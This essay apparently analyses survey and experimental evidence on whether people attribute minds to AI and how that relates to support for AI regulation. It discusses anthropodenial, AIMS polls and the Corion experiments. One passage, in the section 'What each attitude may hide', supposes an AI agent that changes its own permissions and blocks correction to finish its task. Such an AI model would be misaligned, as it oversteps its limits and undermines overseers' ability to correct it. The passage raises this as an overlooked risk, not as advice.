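### Why people may be inclined to deny

In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she had a confused maternal instinct or was repeating her training. De Waal observes that nobody raises such doubts about a person who rescues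 an injured dog.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggests that thinking about the mechanism behind an AI's behaviour makes people less likely to see a mind in the AI. A user who has just learned that a chatbot predicts the next word may therefore stop asking what it could do. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls this error "artificial mind blindness" and contrasts it with "artificial mind projection", inferring a human-like mind from fluent behaviour alone.

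De Waal argues that when two closely related species behave alike, similar mental processes probably lie behind the behaviour. This argument does not transfer easily to AI. Unlike gorillas, chatbots share no recent ancestor with humans, and they learn from human writing, which would make them sound human even without similar mental processes. Freire and colleagues therefore warn that familiar comparisons of behaviour may be unreliable for AI. Calling someone's disbelief in chatbot feelings "anthropodenial" also assumes that chatbots have feelings.

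His research method is more useful here. It uses human-like descriptions to generate testable predictions. A researcher who suspects that chimpanzees deceive one another can predict how they would behave if they did, then look for that behavior. Researchers can do the same with an AI system that seems to hide its mistakes, without deciding whether it feels guilty. Someone who dismisses the description as a category error might never run the test.

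Denial may also protect people's sense of being special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by the Stanford researchers Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic, and ten that they considered distinctively human, including having desires and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect".

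If people respond to AI's progress by treating desires as central to humanity, they may become less willing to believe that a machine has them. Santoro and Monin did not test this link, and a person can think that desires are essential to being human while also believing that a machine has some. The researchers had expected participants to give lower ratings to logic and the other shared attributes. Participants did not, so they were not simply dismissing whatever machines can do.

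### What each attitude may hide

Loss of control is the risk people are most likely to overlook when they deny that AI has wants or feelings. A manager might let an AI agent run a company's accounts and change its own permissions, believing that a program cannot be ambitious. The manager may check for hackers and careless employees but never ask whether the agent could block a correction so that it can finish its task. The instrumental argument is a reason to ask, though it cannot show how likely the problem is.

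Seeing a mind in a chatbot may lead people to overlook more ordinary risks. A user who thinks a chatbot understands their illness and wishes them well may not check its advice. This kind of misplaced trust is one of Mitchell's two main worries about AI, along with fake information. In the quiz study of ChatGPT's advice, people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT seemed to follow its advice less, which suggests that the danger comes more from seeing intelligence in a chatbot than from seeing feelings.

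Critics of human-like language fear that attributing desires and feelings to a chatbot may also hide the company's responsibility, although wording experiments by Hou and colleagues found little sign of this. Someone who sees a chatbot as a product has an obvious reason to ask who made it.

People who see a mind in AI and people who see only a program can both misjudge its risks if they rely on those beliefs instead of evidence about what the system does. Someone who sees a mind may expect a dangerous system to seem angry or resentful, and so overlook a polite one that is pursuing the wrong objective. They may also assume that a friendly chatbot has a friend's scruples. Someone who sees only a program, like the participant who preferred "automatic pattern matching" to AI, may trust it as they would a calculator.

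## Do beliefs about AI minds change support for regulation?

Beliefs about AI minds probably change support for regulation only a little. People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want governments to slow it down or ban parts of it. But in the Corion experiments, perceived autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans, and the effect of perceived feelings changed direction from one experiment to another. The experiments were too small to rule out a slight effect, though they make a large one unlikely. Most Americans already want tighter control of AI, often for reasons that don't require it to have a mind.

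### What Americans wanted in 2026

In a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC research centre conducted in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast (76% against 54%), but the parties hardly differed on the importance of human control.

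Someone can want human control of AI without thinking that it has a will of its own, just as people want human control of nuclear power stations. A question in another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), comes closer to measuring perceived autonomy. The poll found that most Americans worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people". This wording combines independence with harm, so it can't show whether independence alone would worry anyone.

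Many people are more afraid of how other people will use AI than of AI itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results for Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Someone who is certain that AI wants nothing can share that worry and support strict laws because of it.

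Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports a Politico poll on whether AI will lead to human extinction. In the poll, 63% saw at least a "moderate risk", including 20% who saw a "significant risk" and 17% who thought extinction "almost certain". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the finding, because there is a majority only if it includes the 26% who chose "moderate risk", and they may not be terrified.

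### The 2023 baseline

Two AIMS surveys in 2023 included questions about specific policies. The second took place a few weeks after the first and had more questions about AI's dangers. The table shows how many people agreed with some of the proposals that Anthis and colleagues tested. A dash means the survey did not include the proposal.

| Proposal | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation that slows AI development | – | 71.0% |
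| Ban on AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Ban on sentient AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | – | 64.4% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | – | 62.9% |
| Ban on applications that put the welfare of AI at risk | 56.0% | – |
| "Bill of rights" for sentient AI | – | 39.4% |
| Legal rights for sentient AI | 37.7% | – |
| Legal rights for all AI | – | 26.8% |

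Before the 2021 survey, Anthis and colleagues asked forecasters what share of respondents would support banning sentient AI. The median prediction was 24.4%, but the result was 57.7%. Slightly more people wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, whose minds nobody doubts, so the result does not show that people are especially afraid of artificial minds. Many respondents may simply be wary of any technology that sounds like science fiction.

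Majority support for bans can be consistent with CBS News's finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, because a ban on smarter-than-human AI would still allow companies to develop other kinds. AIMS also asked about each proposal separately, so respondents could support both slowing AI and banning part of it.

More people now think AI is developing too fast. In the second AIMS survey of 2023, 48.9% said so. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February 2026. This comparison is fairer than most because both surveys offered a "not sure" option and similar shares chose it (18.6% and 16%).

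Growing belief in AI minds does not explain this change well. The share of Americans who say that a sentient AI already exists did not grow between 2021 and 2024. Worry also grew most among people who seem unlikely to have started seeing minds in AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In the 2024 comparison of AIMS and Prolific samples, more liberal respondents saw slightly less mind in AI. Politics, news coverage or experience with the technology could each have raised concern without changing anyone's beliefs about AI minds.

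### Banning sentient AI and giving it rights

People can consistently want both a ban on sentient AI and legal rights for it, because whether anyone should create such an AI is a separate question from how people should treat one that exists. Similarly, someone can oppose breeding dogs that will struggle to breathe and still want a vet to treat the ones already born.

Concern for AI's welfare can even be the reason for a ban. The AIMS questions on bans drew on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wanted a moratorium on artificial consciousness because conscious machines might suffer. In the first 2023 survey, 47.9% supported a global ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent. Such a right could also restrict development, because companies would have less reason to build a sentient AI if they needed its consent to use it.

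The figures that usually appear together, 69% support for the ban and 38% for legal rights, can't tell us how many people support both, because they come from different samples. If they came from the same sample, at least 7% of people would have to support both, since the figures add up to 107%. The first survey, which asked about both, found 61.5% support for the ban and 37.7% for legal rights. These add up to 99.2%, so it is possible, though unlikely, that nobody supported both.

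The "bill of rights" question gives a better answer, because the same people who answered it also answered the question on banning sentient AI. If both percentages are shares of the whole sample, the overlap must be at least

69.5 + 39.4 − 100 = 8.9%.

As many as 39.4% of people could want both a bill of rights and a ban, if everyone who wanted a bill of rights also wanted a ban. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.695 × 0.394). The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must want both, and probably a good many do.

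Fewer people support rights for AI than express moral concern for it. Among respondents, 67.9% agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", and 71.1% thought that sentient AI deserves respect. People may associate legal rights with voting or owning property, which they could deny to an AI while still objecting to cruelty.

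### Risk, trust and support for restrictions

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the second 2023 AIMS survey to examine what predicts support for regulation. Their regressions include 1,098 of the 1,099 people in the sample. They measured two kinds of support on seven-point scales. Support for slowing AI combined responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation, one of them worded so that agreement meant opposition. Support for bans combined responses to the proposed bans on smarter-than-human AI, large data centres and sentient AI.

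Perceived risk was the average response to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. The last three resemble the harm scale in the Corion experiments, which makes the results easier to compare.

Bullock and colleagues also measured three kinds of trust:

- Trust in government combined a direct question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
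- Trust in the industry covered companies in general, whether developers put safety before profit, and whether they can control all versions of their AI.
- Trust in the technology covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

The published average for developers' control, 4.84, seems to be a copying error, because it is also the average for one of the government questions. The overall industry score of 3.34 is possible only if the average for control was about 3.4, which is below the midpoint, whereas 4.84 would suggest that people were fairly confident about developers' control.

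Each standardised coefficient in the table is the difference in support, in standard deviations, between two people who differ by one standard deviation on the corresponding measure and are alike on everything else in the model.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
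| Trust in the industry | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in the technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

All the models also include age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. On their own, these explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans. In the full model, older people and women were slightly more supportive of both, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.11. Education made no difference. The published table's link between more exposure to AI and more support for slowing it (0.16) looks like another copying error. The entry is identical to the one for trust in government, including the test statistic, and an alternative version of the model gives −0.03.

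Perceived risk is clearly the strongest predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk (1.62 points on the seven-point scale) is associated with about 0.76 points more support for slowing AI (0.49 × 1.56) and 0.96 points more support for bans (0.59 × 1.63). Perceived risk alone would explain 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 41% of the variation in support for bans (the squares of the correlations, 0.60 and 0.64).

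The result for government trust is easy to misread. Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. Yet the simple correlation between the trust index and support for slowing AI was about −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient becomes positive because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and both of these go with less support. Ignoring the demographic variables, we can recover the simple correlation from the coefficients and the correlations between the kinds of trust:

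0.23 + 0.50 × (−0.27) + 0.39 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.05.

Trust in government is linked to support for regulation directly, through trust in the industry, and through trust in the technology. The last two links run in opposite directions, so government trust predicts support for regulation only among people who trust companies and AI equally.

Part of that link reflects a belief that regulation can work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question about trust in governments, the coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08 for both outcomes. People may support a law because they think governments can enforce it, even if they don't much like governments.

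Recent polls suggest people can distrust politicians and still want regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, but about twice as many wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Some may prefer that experts make the decisions. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents' top choices to decide on the development of advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth.

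Trust in AI may also affect support for regulation less than the coefficients suggest when that trust changes for political reasons. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, close to the 62% of Democrats who did.

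The paper by Bullock and colleagues has "digital minds" in its title, but none of its regressions includes mind attribution. The regressions show that people who see more risk support more restrictions, but they can't show whether people who attribute more mind to AI do too. The same respondents rated language models on 14 mental capacities, and the data are public, so these ratings could easily be added to the model. This would show whether they predict support and how much of that link perceived risk explains.

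Even the link between perceived risk and support for regulation may partly reflect a general dislike of AI. Someone who detests AI may agree that it will harm future generations and that governments should ban it, without the first belief causing the second. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, treats the Politico result on extinction as a sign of how negative opinion of AI has become, and warns against assuming the majority is right about the risk.

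Some respondents also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. The risk and ban scales are vulnerable to this because agreement always indicates concern. The scale for slowing AI is less vulnerable because it includes a reversed statement. This may be one reason why perceived risk predicts support for bans more strongly than support for slowing AI.

### From seeing a mind to supporting a ban

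The Corion experiments may have missed a small effect of autonomy on support for bans. We can check this by estimating how large the effect should be and calculating whether the experiments could have detected it.

In the largest experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by a Cohen's d of about 0.11. The correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.58. If autonomy affects support only by raising perceived harm, the expected effect is

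0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06.

Whether the experiment could detect such an effect depends on how much the difference between two groups varies by chance. For groups of 726 and 725 people, the standard error of d is

√(1/726 + 1/725) ≈ 0.0525.

The experiment had an 80% chance of producing a significant result only if the true effect was at least 0.15, about 2.8 times the standard error. If the true effect was 0.06, the chance was only about one in five, and researchers would need more than 8,000 people to raise it to 80%.

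The table shows the same calculation for all three experiments that varied autonomy, using figures from Pauketat and colleagues. For Experiments 3 and 4, the published statistics give the size of the effect on support for bans but not its direction.

| Experiment | Effect on harm | Correlation of harm and bans | Expected effect on bans | Observed effect on bans | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
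| 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.06 (size only) | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | under 0.01 (size only) | 0.15 |

The effect in Experiment 1 was almost exactly as large as expected, although it was far from statistically significant. The later effects were smaller than expected, but chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval in Experiment 4 runs from about −0.1 to 0.1, which includes both 0.06 and zero.

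The same interval also limits how large the effect could be. If 63% of people support a ban and their underlying opinions follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.06 standard deviations would raise support to about 65%, and an increase of 0.11, roughly the top of the interval, would raise it to about 67%. Even the larger increase would require a change in belief as extreme as the one the Corion descriptions produced.

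Other features of a survey can affect support as much. When Anthis and colleagues asked about a six-month pause in AI development, support was 69.1% after a summary of the case for it and 65.9% when they framed the question from the critics' side. Support for banning sentient AI differed by eight points between the two 2023 surveys.

The most doubtful assumption behind the expected effect of 0.06 is that the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans exists entirely because perceived harm causes support. There is some support for this assumption in the regression by Bullock and colleagues, where the coefficient for bans was still 0.59 after they adjusted for trust and demographics. But they could not adjust for a general dislike of AI. If only half of the correlation is causal, the expected effect falls to about 0.03, and a study would need more than 30,000 people to detect it.

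The calculation also assumes that autonomy affects support for bans only through perceived harm. In Experiment 4, however, autonomy also increased moral concern for AI (d = 0.24), which could reduce support for bans. To cancel the effect of perceived harm completely, each standard deviation increase in moral concern would have to lower support by about 0.26 standard deviations. That is possible, but it would be a fairly strong link.

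Finally, the calculation treats the extra harm that people perceived in autonomous AI like any other perceived harm, though this extra harm may be less likely to make them want a ban. Exploratory analyses by Pauketat and colleagues fit this possibility, because they found a path from perceived autonomy to perceived harm that did not extend to support for bans.

Describing what an AI does might influence people more than describing what it is like. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier findings that people generalise from one AI's actions to AI as a whole. In the study by Złotowski and colleagues, the robots that increased opposition to robotics research could disregard human commands, whereas Corion used its independence to read about the wind.

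### Does moral concern raise or lower support for bans?

People who care about AI might support a ban on creating sentient AI to prevent suffering, or oppose one because they sympathise with such beings. The Corion experiments do not show which response is more common. The sentient Corion generally increased moral concern, but support for bans rose in Experiment 2 (d = 0.30), fell in Experiment 3 (d = −0.15) and barely changed in Experiment 4. The average effect, weighted by sample size, is within 0.02 of zero.

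The difference between Experiments 2 and 3 is hard to dismiss as chance, because results this far apart would occur in only about two of every thousand pairs of experiments if the true effects were the same. Perceived harm could explain roughly half of the increase in support for bans in Experiment 2. Sentience raised perceived harm by 0.32, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.49, so we would expect support to rise by about 0.16.

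Sympathy could explain the decrease in Experiment 3, where the sentient Corion raised moral concern by 0.41 without raising perceived harm. If sympathy caused the whole decrease, each standard deviation increase in moral concern lowered support for bans by about 0.38. In Experiment 4, sentience raised moral concern by 0.28, so at that rate support should have fallen by about 0.10. Support changed by about 0.01, and a fall of 0.10 is barely consistent with the data. Sympathy therefore does not seem to reduce support for bans reliably.

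The effect may depend on what a law restricts. A reader who pities an overworked assistant has an obvious reason to support a ban on applications that put AI welfare at risk. The Corion experiments did not measure support for such a ban, which 56% of AIMS respondents favoured. If moral concern makes people favour laws that protect AI and oppose laws that would prevent it from existing, the two effects could cancel out in a single score for "support for regulation".

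### Support for a law is not the same as making it a priority

Beliefs about AI could also affect politics by changing how much people care about the issue, but even belief in an extreme danger seems to make little difference. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

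One quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and did rank AI that high, or roughly 7% of everyone who expected extinction. Among other voters, about 5% ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes both estimates uncertain, but voters who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

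They may expect the danger to come long after the next election, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Some may have chosen "likely" to express dislike of AI rather than to give a considered forecast. The two-issue limit would also leave out AI for a voter who ranked it third, behind prices and health care.
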